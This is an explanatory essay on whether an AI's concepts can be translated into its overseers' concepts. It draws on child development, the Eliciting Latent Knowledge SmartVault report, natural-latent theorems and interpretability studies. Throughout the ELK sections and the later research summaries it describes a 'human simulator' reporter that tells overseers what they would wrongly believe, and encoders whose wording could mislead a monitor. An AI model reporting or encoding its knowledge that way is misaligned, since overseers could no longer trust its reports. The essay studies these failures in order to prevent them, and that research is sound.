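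A concept is easier to learn if it has parts that are worth learning separately. Pupils can learn density through weight and volume, for example, and can practise each separately. But if a stronger mind's concept depended on thousands of details that follow no simpler pattern, its parts would be as arbitrary as the whole, and the learner would have to memorise them before any of them was useful. If the details exceed what the learner can store, no sequence of lessons will be enough. The reverse worry is that a human concept might have a translation too long to fit in an AI system.

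The learner may still grasp a simpler concept that usually gives the same results, though it will sometimes be wrong. The learner can also have a name for something without knowing its content, just as someone who has never read *The Hobbit* can ask a librarian for it. Similarly, an overseer could ask an AI system to apply one of the AI's concepts by name, but would have no independent way to check the answer.

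### Teaching weight and density

Density is defined by a one-line formula, so the concept is small enough for anyone to learn, but the formula means little to a child who has not yet separated weight from density. Carey says such a child can read it only as "something equals something else divided by something". In her terms, the formula is a placeholder, and the teacher's job is to help pupils give it meaning.

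Carey describes a curriculum by Carol Smith that does this in stages. Pupils who say that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain how 50 grains can weigh something. They weigh a fingerprint and a signature on a very sensitive balance, and see that a thing can have weight even if an ordinary scale doesn't register it. They then work with drawings of equal-sized boxes containing dots. Boxes stand for volume and dots for weight, so density is the number of dots per box. Two drawings with the same number of boxes can have different numbers of dots, which shows how objects of the same size can differ in weight. Pupils later use these drawings to work out what will float in various liquids.

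In *Using Conceptual Models to Facilitate Conceptual Change*, Smith, Snir and Grosslight (1992) tested an earlier curriculum that used computer models and simulations. They interviewed 40 American pupils individually before and after the lessons. In the first study, 18 sixth graders, who are usually 11 or 12, had eight lessons. In the second, 12 sixth graders and 10 seventh graders had 16 lessons, which also covered how density changes when materials expand with heat. Before the lessons, most pupils in both studies did not consistently distinguish weight from density.

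Smith, Snir and Grosslight call the teaching "moderately effective". It helped some pupils, but not all, to separate the two concepts, and helped others to strengthen a distinction they had already begun to make. The longer course seemed to work better, although it also covered more material and had different pupils. Interviews before and after a course can't by themselves show how much pupils would have improved without it, but TERC's later *Inferring material composition from weight and size* suggests that teaching makes a difference. It compared specially taught pupils with a control group as they worked out what cylinders were made of. The taught pupils did about as well as the control group in third grade, and better in fourth and fifth, when they had to take account of differences in size.

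The 1992 lessons most helped the pupils who already had some idea that two separate quantities were involved. This fits Rule and Piantadosi's account, since these pupils had less left to learn. The result also shows that a concept can be hard to learn without being large. According to Carey, a large proportion of secondary-school students never separate weight from density, even though schools try to teach them the difference.

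## When an AI's world model drops the overseer's concepts

A pupil who hasn't yet learned to distinguish weight from density can still get a useful answer by asking an adult whether a raft will float. The pupil doesn't need the adult's concepts, because the adult knows what the pupil means by "float". Likewise, an overseer who can't learn an AI system's concepts depends on the system to represent the overseer's concepts at least in part.

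### How far the comparison with children goes

So far the child has stood for the overseer and the adult for the more capable AI. But every adult was once a child, and still has the child's core cognition and the same kind of body. An AI system was never its overseer and had no early stage at which it held only human concepts, so we can't expect it to keep traces of them for the reasons that adults keep traces of childhood theories.

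Language models have another source of human concepts, because they are trained largely to predict text that people wrote. Pierucci and colleagues expect this, along with later training on human instructions and preferences, to give them many human categories. People growing up, by contrast, never have to predict what thousands of four-year-olds will say, which may be one reason psychologists misunderstood for so long what children mean by "alive".

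In other respects, a language model's task is unlike anything people do. The forum post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that a model has to predict how often people would choose each of several wordings that mean the same thing. The model also receives text in chunks called tokens. "Tree" and "tree" can be separate tokens, while the different meanings of "tree" share one. We also can't judge how much a model's concepts overlap with ours from the human concepts that researchers have already found inside models. Pierucci and colleagues call these a biased sample, because most methods start with a human concept and search for it.

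Developers also have more control over an AI's concepts than parents have over a child's. They choose the data and the rewards, and they can penalise some kinds of internal computation. A 2021 report examines how they might use this control to make an AI tell people what it knows.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its owner can't follow how its many moving parts work together, so an AI system operates them. One component, the predictor, takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

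But a video can look good whether the vault stopped a robber or someone swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. Extra cameras would help, though Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera. Instead, they use the predictor's calculations, which must reflect a swap somehow if the predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show afterward. They add a second component, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

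People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. They might let a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope that the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something they can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate what could go wrong by supposing that the predictor and the owner each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The owner's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

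One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. For example, it finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the owner's locations they fall in. If *s* is the state of the world according to the predictor, the direct translator bases its answer on the translated state, *T*(*s*). Another possible reporter, the human simulator, ignores most of the predictor's variables. It works out what the owner would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, together called *v*, and bases its answer on those beliefs, *B*(*v*).

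| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond in place | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| The robber takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The robber leaves an obvious fake | A lump of glass | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | The diamond apparently in place | "Gone" | "Still there" |

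The two reporters give different answers only in the last case. People can't label that case correctly, and if they label it incorrectly, they reward the human simulator for repeating their mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, any AI that performs optimally in every situation will say what the evaluator would believe rather than what it believes itself. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, feedback on the AI's behaviour can't guarantee an honest system. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that such training may produce an AI that reports what the evaluator would believe, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI.

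Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the people who train it model the world with the same variables. An AI could therefore fail to report what it knows even if it had exactly our concepts. If its concepts differ from ours, we also have to work out whether *T* exists and how to find it.

### From better understanding to unfamiliar concepts

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter and a "breaker" looks for any plausible situation where that method would fail. One such situation is enough to defeat the proposal, so the game shows what could go wrong but not how likely it is.

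The builder first suggests that a trusted person should operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This catches a reporter that copies what an ordinary observer would think. But the breaker imagines a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts. It would detect any trick a person could devise, but miss an attack that relies on facts about transistors that nobody understands.

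The builder then proposes using AI assistants to speed up science until people understand transistors as well as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these assistants would be honest and effective. The breaker replies that science may be an inefficient way to gain the knowledge. The predictor instead learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Training an AI to predict how a protein folds may take far less compute than training one that can also explain why it folds that way. On any reasonable budget, people might therefore understand less than the predictor.

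The builder suggests that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if gradient descent found it and science could not. Ideally, the new model would add an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the breaker points out that the best model may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, or may keep variables with those names but change what they stand for. Christiano and colleagues consider the second case just as bad, and worse if nobody notices the change.

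The builder hoped the AI would keep the human concepts within a larger system, but in the breaker's counterexample it replaces them. With the replacement model, the owner could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. A concept whose meaning had changed would be harder to detect than a missing concept. *Alignment Games* (2026), which proposes a way for people and AI systems to compare their interpretations during joint work, warns that such differences can stay hidden when both use the same words.

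Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They compare the situation to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our own universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but with the code they could watch the simulation run and look for the parts that correspond to everyday things. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. Studying the code this way is much like learning Priestley's language instead of translating it. But Christiano and colleagues still lack the procedure they want, which would recognise the right correspondence in any model.

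They also admit that they can't say precisely what the translation should do, or why we should expect one to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because both correspond to reality, so we should be able to go from one to reality and then to the other. The four-block example shows how this can fail. The density-only mind knew which blocks would float but couldn't tell whether a block weighed over 100 grams. Whether the predictor's variables determine the owner's is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what information the predictor had to keep.

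### Lower-level, higher-level and messy mismatches

Two minds have an ontology mismatch when their concepts have no simple translation. In one form, an AI thinks at a lower level than people do, in terms of atoms rather than solid objects. People's concepts can still be recovered, since the positions of the atoms determine where the diamond is, but the rule for doing so may be very long. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this kind of mismatch is likely, and expect translation to be relatively easy if it does occur.

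An AI may also model the world at a higher level, forecasting what a society will do from principles about how ideas spread without representing what any individual believes or wants. If its forecasts depend only on the overall pattern, they may not determine whether a particular person agreed to a plan. The AI should still be able to predict what that person would say, and a reporter might then pass on that prediction as if it were the answer.

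Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not contain anything we would call a concept. They point to language models, in which researchers could recognise only some of the internal structure. But they think it plausible that these models mostly use human concepts that nobody has identified yet.

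The difficulty may grow with the AI's abilities. Suppose developers favour the simplest reporter that fits the training labels. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, so a direct translator might be simpler while the predictor is small. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human. If the predictor represents the world as solid bodies, a fairly short rule can count the people in a room. The rule has to be longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or quantum fields. At some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

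Developers could instead reward the reporter for answering early, using whatever the predictor works out first. This would favour the direct translator if the predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, as one would expect. But a careful robber could reverse that order by rigging the camera to show the diamond permanently and only then deciding whether to steal it. Once the predictor has registered the rigged camera, it can infer that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is. The reward would then favour a reporter that gives the owner's belief.

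### Predicting people and answering them

A natural reply is that, to predict people well, an AI must represent their concepts, since it could hardly predict what they will say about trees without something that corresponds to "tree". If so, the AI still has the human concepts, and developers only have to connect the reporter to them.

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* accepts the premise but not the conclusion. People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that a good enough fake can fool, and an AI that predicts people will model that procedure, including its mistakes. But when people ask whether something is a tree, they want to know whether it really is one. They would take back a "yes" on learning that the tree was papier-mâché, and they can refine their idea of a tree by studying biology. This idea of a real tree is less useful than the procedure for predicting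 what people will say.

An adult can predict that a child will choose the tall glass because the child thinks it holds more juice, but the adult would mislead the child by repeating that judgement as a fact about the juice. In the same way, an AI can have a concept in its model of people without using it in its model of the world. A reporter that draws on the model of people is a human simulator.

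One reader of the post objected that AI systems will also learn by acting in the world while people reward them, so a system that has to cut down trees for someone would need to learn which things are trees. The reply was that the person giving the rewards can still be fooled, for instance if the system cuts down a tree and replaces it with a papier-mâché one.

It also wouldn't be enough for the AI to understand that we want the real answer. The post describes a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule of a scene, who knows exactly what "Is there a tree?" means but still has to find the tree among the molecules. The main hope in the post is that some concepts are useful to any mind that models the world. An AI would then have a concept of a tree, or something close to it, separate from its model of what people say. This seems more plausible for trees and diamonds than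 for "honest" or "fair", which describe how people treat one another.

### Cases that human concepts don't settle

Even a perfect direct translator could face questions with no settled answer, such as whether a diamond is still the same diamond after a thief has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and ask only for honest answers to straightforward questions. People would then apply their own values to the answers, so the AI would have to learn human concepts but not human values.

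It may be impossible to separate people's concepts from what they want. Suppose a procedure turned things into exact mirror images, molecule by molecule. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A mirror-image dog might pass every examination of its organs and then starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. Suppose also that an AI has learned from ordinary cases what people mean by "the diamond is still here" and "the dog is healthy". It must decide whether mirroring is a harmless change, like rotation, or one that the concept doesn't cover. The procedure is the same for both, so the answer depends on what people want from diamonds and from dogs.

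The AI could answer "unclear" whenever a case is too unfamiliar, and its planner could avoid such cases. This works for many purposes, because keeping a diamond safe doesn't require an opinion on every arrangement of its atoms. But the AI would still need to know which changes make a case unfamiliar, and no list of approved changes would cover every procedure that a very capable system might invent. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have no reason to ask whether the dog could eat, even though asking would get a clear answer.

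### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a preprint of a 2026 book chapter, Conitzer questions whether we should want a superintelligent AI to serve us according to our own concepts. Nobody can give an example of an option beyond human imagination, so Conitzer writes the memoirs of humans who serve ants according to the ants' concepts.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when the ants start dying. In another, they are free to study and soon identify a deadly fungus, but they may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a third, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, and they settle other planets to protect the ants, who have no concept of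 a planet. In the last, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light.

The fungus is a weaker objection to the direct translator than it appears. Ants can't understand an antifungal, but in the story they can presumably tell whether their colony is alive. A reporter could tell them that the colony will survive under one plan and die under the other, and they could choose without knowing why the outcomes differ. The story counts against restricting an AI to familiar actions, but not against judging the results in familiar terms. More generally, the details of a plan that an overseer can't understand may matter to the overseer only through effects it can understand.

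The last memoir is harder to answer because the ants can't understand the results themselves. Nothing that ants care about determines whether they should travel near the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand it would be different creatures. The council could maximise the ants' pleasure, but it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

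Conitzer acknowledges that the gap between people and AI may be smaller than this, because language, culture and help from AI might let people keep learning enough to take part in decisions. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible but sees no grounds for confidence, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp. Children are a more hopeful comparison, because they can learn many of the concepts they lack.

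### Recent attempts

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault report, received 197 proposals for solving the problem and awarded $274,000 in prizes. Four years later, Friedl and colleagues still treat the problem as unsolved. Most recent experiments address the human simulator rather than mismatched concepts.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, label each training example with a description of the evaluator, then ask the model for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in its training. In one test, they rewarded a model for agreeing with users' answers to one-digit additions, and the labels described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When they then specified an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 22 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 48 per cent after training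 without labels. But in three of the nine training runs, the method did not overcome the model's tendency to agree. The method also assumes that the model already has a suitable concept of a better evaluator, which is safe to assume for small sums but not for plans that nobody can follow.

Other researchers build tools that resemble the reporter. One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two networks, one that describes a model's internal state in English and one that reconstructs the state from the description. Developers train the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that accurate reconstruction can't show that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. If the first network consistently swapped some words for others and the second swapped them back, the reconstruction would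 be just as accurate, but the reader would be misled. This result makes precise the worry that variables could keep their names while their meanings change.

Denamganaï then tested whether a language model could use descriptions of two models' internal states to pick out the true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in a detail or two. On a scale where 0 is the score with mismatched evidence and 100 is perfect, it scored 12 with the descriptions of one model and about 25 with those of the other. With the transcript, it scored between 92 and 100. Most of the necessary detail was missing from the descriptions, and a private code between the networks did not explain the failure. In another test, a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state whether a hint had caused its answer, but none of the descriptions mentioned the hint.

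*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models that answer questions about another model's internal state. It finds that further training on specialised material can leave these models unable to detect particular concepts.

All these tests use things that people already have words for. *MechELK* (2026) does too. It tries to recover hidden knowledge using ordinary factual questions, including 1,200 for models that researchers had trained to answer wrongly. Success on such tests would show that an AI can report what it knows when it shares our concepts, but it wouldn't show what happens when the AI doesn't share them.

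Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest reply would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model of the world, but they don't answer. The same difficulty arises with Carey's daughter Eliza, who decided that her toy bear was dead. If she had asked an adult whether it was, "yes" would have matched her concept but been false in the adult's sense, while she might have taken a truthful "no" to mean that the bear was alive.

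## When a weaker mind's concepts can be computed from a stronger one's

An adult could still have helped Eliza by working out what she counted as dead and answering in her sense of the word. An AI can do the same for its overseers only if its own concepts determine how theirs apply. Christiano and colleagues expected such a translation to exist but could not say why. Mathematicians can now state some conditions that guarantee it exists.

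### Carrying a goal into a new model

An early attempt dealt with a single agent that changes its own concepts. De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that programmers may define an agent's goal in terms of its first model of the world. For example, they might tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it can't evaluate its goal until someone translates the goal into the new model's terms.

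De Blanc's method looks for a rule that matches each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or divides it among several, and a second rule that does the same in the other direction. With a good pair of rules, you can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get the right answer. The agent then values each new state as much as the old states that match it.

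In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the middle square of the new corridor about equally between the two middle squares of the old one. The right-hand square therefore kept its full value and the others had none, as one would hope. But if the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the new middle square would have received about half the value, and it is unclear what that would mean.

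de Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is impractical for large models. It also returns the best match it finds, however poor, so it can't show whether the old goal really has a counterpart in the new model.

### Alice, Bob and the natural latent

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when a counterpart must exist. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the pictures from two cameras. To explain why the observations are related, each agent uses a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers but does not observe. Alice's latent variable is A and Bob's is B. If Alice is the overseer and Bob is the AI, Alice wants a guarantee that B determines A, whatever B turns out to be.

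The theorem depends on two properties. A latent variable mediates between two observations if they are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B)

Suppose someone rolls a loaded die many times. The early rolls help you predict the later ones only if you don't already know how the die is loaded, so the loading mediates between the early and late rolls.

A latent variable is redundant across two observations if you can work it out from either one alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour.

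Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in a distant portion.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations, and that A and B each mediate between those observations. Alice can then be certain that A is a function of B, whichever B Bob uses, if and only if A is also redundant.

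### Why the theorem holds

Suppose A is a yes-or-no variable that Alice can read from either observation. Take any value of B, and let *p* be the probability that A is "yes" given that value. Because B mediates, the two observations are independent given that value, and so are Alice's two readings of A. The probability that both readings are "yes" is then *p* × *p*. But the two readings always agree, so this probability also equals *p*. The only numbers that equal their own squares are 0 and 1, so the value of B determines whether A is "yes". If A has more than two possible values, the same argument works for each of them.

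The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Once you know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it, so X₁ mediates trivially. Bob could equally use X₂. If A has to be a function of whichever variable Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so it is redundant.

The first half of this proof never uses the assumption that A mediates. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader explained that the theorem still needs it because A could otherwise be a constant, which is a function of everything and carries no information. An overseer who already has a useful concept in mind needs only that her concept is redundant and that the AI's latent variable mediates.

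### An example with three bits

Let X₁ consist of two bits, S and N₁, and let X₂ consist of S and N₂. The three bits are independent fair coin flips. The observations share S, and N₁ and N₂ are private noise. The table shows how much uncertainty remains about S and N₁ for someone who knows only a given latent variable.

| Latent variable | Mediates? | Redundant? | Uncertainty about S | Uncertainty about N₁ |
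|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| S and N₁ (all of X₁) | yes | no | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| S and N₂ (all of X₂) | yes | no | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| S, N₁ and N₂ | yes | no | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| N₁ | no | no | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Every latent variable that mediates between the observations determines S, as the theorem requires. Alice has no such guarantee for N₁. S alone is enough for Bob to explain everything the observations have in common, and S carries no information about N₁. He is left with one full bit of uncertainty about N₁, as the density-only mind was about whether a block weighed over 100 grams. Bob could find out N₁ by looking at X₁ again, but he can't get it from S.

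Bob may also represent S only through a combination of variables. Suppose he uses two variables, N₁ and a bit D that is 1 when S and N₁ differ and 0 when they match. Together they determine S, but neither carries any information about S on its own. Anyone who inspected Bob's variables one at a time would wrongly conclude that S can't be recovered from them.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

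Noise usually destroys exact redundancy. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) describes two observers who each have a copy of the same fair bit. If noise replaces the second copy with a random bit one per cent of the time, the observers can no longer both work out anything informative with certainty, even though the two copies still share 0.955 bits of information.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore also proved an approximate version, which measures in bits how badly each condition fails. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains when you know B. The mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | B) is how much the observations still reveal about each other when you know B, and it is zero if B mediates exactly. A short proof in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows why the errors simply add up:

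H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂)

(Wentworth and Lorell's own bound replaces the last two terms with twice the larger one.) In the example with one per cent noise, if A is the first observer's bit, only the last term is above zero. That term is 0.045 bits, so any B that mediates exactly leaves at most 0.045 bits of uncertainty about A.

Wentworth and Lorell also consider a case where Carol has a coin and thinks every possible bias is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. The two batches are exactly independent given the coin's bias, so knowing the bias must also leave an average of at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty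 about which side it was.

The exact bias is harder to share. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers a die with an unknown bias that Alice and Bob each roll many times. However many rolls Alice has seen, adding an equal number of Bob's halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her about half a bit of information. This gain doesn't shrink with more rolls, because a finer estimate still leaves finer details uncertain. This suggests that an overseer is more likely to succeed with coarse questions, such as which way a coin leans, than with exact quantities.

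Some latent variables are noisy, meaning they include randomness that the two observations together don't determine. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, used AI systems to prove that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, there is also one that is a function of the observations, with a total error at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one. Readers soon reduced this factor to 96, and tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. With a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits could grow to almost a whole bit, so the result won't be of much practical use until someone proves a smaller factor.

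Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with systems of several concepts. *A summary of Condensation* (2026) illustrates it with points that fall into four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A model of the points might have one variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape all the clusters share. Suppose two agents both attach each piece of information to exactly the observations it affects, and include nothing superfluous. Then each agent's concept, together with the broader concepts above it, determines the other agent's matching concept. This generalises the earlier result that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. But it requires both agents to organise their models in this way, whereas Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use anything that mediates.

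### What an overseer can rely on

The theorem is useful to an overseer mainly because it applies to AI systems nobody has examined. If her concept can be computed from either of two things alone, and she and the AI make the same predictions about those things, then anything the AI uses to explain the connection between the two things must determine her concept, however strange the AI's explanation looks. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to understand each other should use words for natural latents. Scientists could likewise check whether their concepts will carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet.

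However, a more capable AI will often predict things differently from its overseer. They only have to agree about X₁ and X₂, but near-agreement is not always enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the output is independent of the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, since that much evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty.

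Some readers objected that these agents live in very different worlds, so it is no surprise that their concepts differ. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't help the overseer much, because she and the AI can disagree in much the same way. For example, she may trust a camera that the AI knows someone has rigged.

Many concepts that people care about may also fail the redundancy condition. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond in the SmartVault. Each shows whether the diamond appears to be in place, so its appearance is redundant. But a perfect fake would look the same on both cameras, so the real diamond's presence is not redundant. The theorem then guarantees that the owner can recover what a human simulator would report, but not that she can recover whether the diamond is there. Other observations might work better. Any fragment of the object would show whether it is diamond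 or glass, so that difference is redundant across two fragments, as long as she and the AI make the same predictions about them. It is harder to think of two fragments of a conversation that would each show whether the speaker was honest.

Even when a function from B to A must exist, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it or limit how long it would take to compute. It also doesn't show that the AI uses the concept. For example, Bob's variables N₁ and D determine S even if he never combines them. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of the paper's authors warned that anyone who tries to apply this work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

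### Are human concepts natural?

The theorem shows what follows if a concept is natural, but not which concepts are natural. Wentworth favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind in the same environment will form roughly the same concepts. The version relevant here is that most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into a strong AI's ontology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, has argued that AI systems will think in concepts very unlike ours.

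Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Those examples fit a vast number of possible meanings, so babies must have narrowed the meanings down before they heard the word. They also cite evidence that AI models develop concepts similar to ours and to one another's. They draw a less formal argument from their mathematics. A natural latent contains only what every mediating variable must contain, so it suits a system with little capacity for passing on information. It also contains everything that is redundant across the observations, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input.

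Yudkowsky took the opposite view in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, describing AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth called this the main source of their disagreement and gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. If it is right, Wentworth wrote, a 99 per cent chance of doom is reasonable. In that case, people could not reliably give an AI instructions, because it could not represent what their words mean, and research into its internal workings would yield only loose correlations.

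Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the 2022 list. Yudkowsky wrote that finding thoughts about electrons inside an AI would not be surprising, but expected larger differences in concepts about possible actions. The largest differences were expected in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a person judges whether something is "easy to understand" partly by the effort it takes, and an AI may have nothing like effort. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

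One participant replied that an AI that predicts people efficiently should represent their values fairly explicitly, and perhaps also how those values will develop, as an adult can foresee what a young cousin will come to care about. The theorem partly supports this reply. Two large groups of readers would probably agree on which texts are easy to understand, so the concept of ease of understanding is roughly redundant across their reactions. An AI that explains why the groups agree must then have information that determines the concept, even if it has no use for the concept in its own thinking. The argument is weaker for values, because two groups may disagree about what is fair, and nobody has yet observed what either would think after long reflection.

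Other readers asked why a very capable AI couldn't translate for itself. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, replied that an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields wouldn't need to translate. If it had to sit an exam, it could simulate the examiner and give whatever answer would earn the mark. Another participant argued that this fails when no person will judge the result. The AI then has to rely on its own stand-in for human approval, which may have matched people's actual approval only while they were there to be predicted. Wentworth doesn't expect real AI systems to work like this.

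*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AI systems have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their development. An AI could understand these concepts without caring about them, but the essay holds that early understanding makes them more likely to shape what the AI wants. Evolution, by contrast, had no way to aim human motives directly at passing on genes.

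Yudkowsky suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether developers could reliably direct an AI towards a concept, even if the AI's ontology contained a good match for it. Wentworth doesn't expect current training methods to achieve this either, and so doubts that they disagree much about it.

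## What is known about the concepts of larger and stronger AI models

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how very capable systems will think, but researchers can already examine whether the concepts of existing models become more or less like human ones as the models improve. An early guess was that they would become more like human concepts and then less like them. The 2019 forum post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* attributes this guess to Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. In his account, the simplest models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, is a list of how much each input counts. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human level, their concepts become clearer, and beyond that level the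 concepts are "still crisp but now quite alien".

Olah later played the idea down in a comment on another post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, calling it a vague intuition about image models from a talk in about 2017. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard to understand if it has one. AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, is easier to understand than the network with a hidden layer, and its stronger successor InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah called these observations unsystematic and listed other possible explanations. Weak models might, for instance, memorise quirks of their training images or pack more features into overlapping directions. If overlap is the cause, a weak model could have ordinary concepts that are hard to separate.

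The curve fits language models less well. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that tiny language models are easier to understand than large ones. "Human level" is also hard to place on a single scale, because a model can far exceed people at one task and fall short at another. None of Olah's observations concerned the last part of the curve, where concepts become alien. The 2019 post suggests that this part may reflect only the limits of an unaided human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance could keep understanding stronger models.

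### Larger models and longer training

The most direct test is to list the features of a weaker and a stronger model and see which appear in both. Researchers usually get these lists from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a long dictionary. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared the dictionaries of two Google models, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B (roughly two and nine billion parameters). They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most closely with its own, then measured how similar the two sets of paired features were.

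The middle layers were the most alike, though how alike depended a good deal on the measure. Similarity peaked at 0.73 on a measure based on combinations of features that line up across the models, while randomly paired features scored below 0.04. It peaked at only 0.22 on a measure of whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

The study can't show what share of the smaller model's concepts the larger one kept, because the method pairs every feature in the smaller dictionary with another, however poor the match. In the middle layers, the activity of paired features had an average correlation of about 0.6, which means one feature accounts for only about 36 per cent of the variation in the other. Many of these pairs may therefore represent related concepts rather than the same one.

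A feature of a weaker model that has no match in a stronger one would be only weak evidence that the stronger model lacks the concept. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. A researcher who compared two such dictionaries for the same model could wrongly conclude that the model lacked some of its own concepts.

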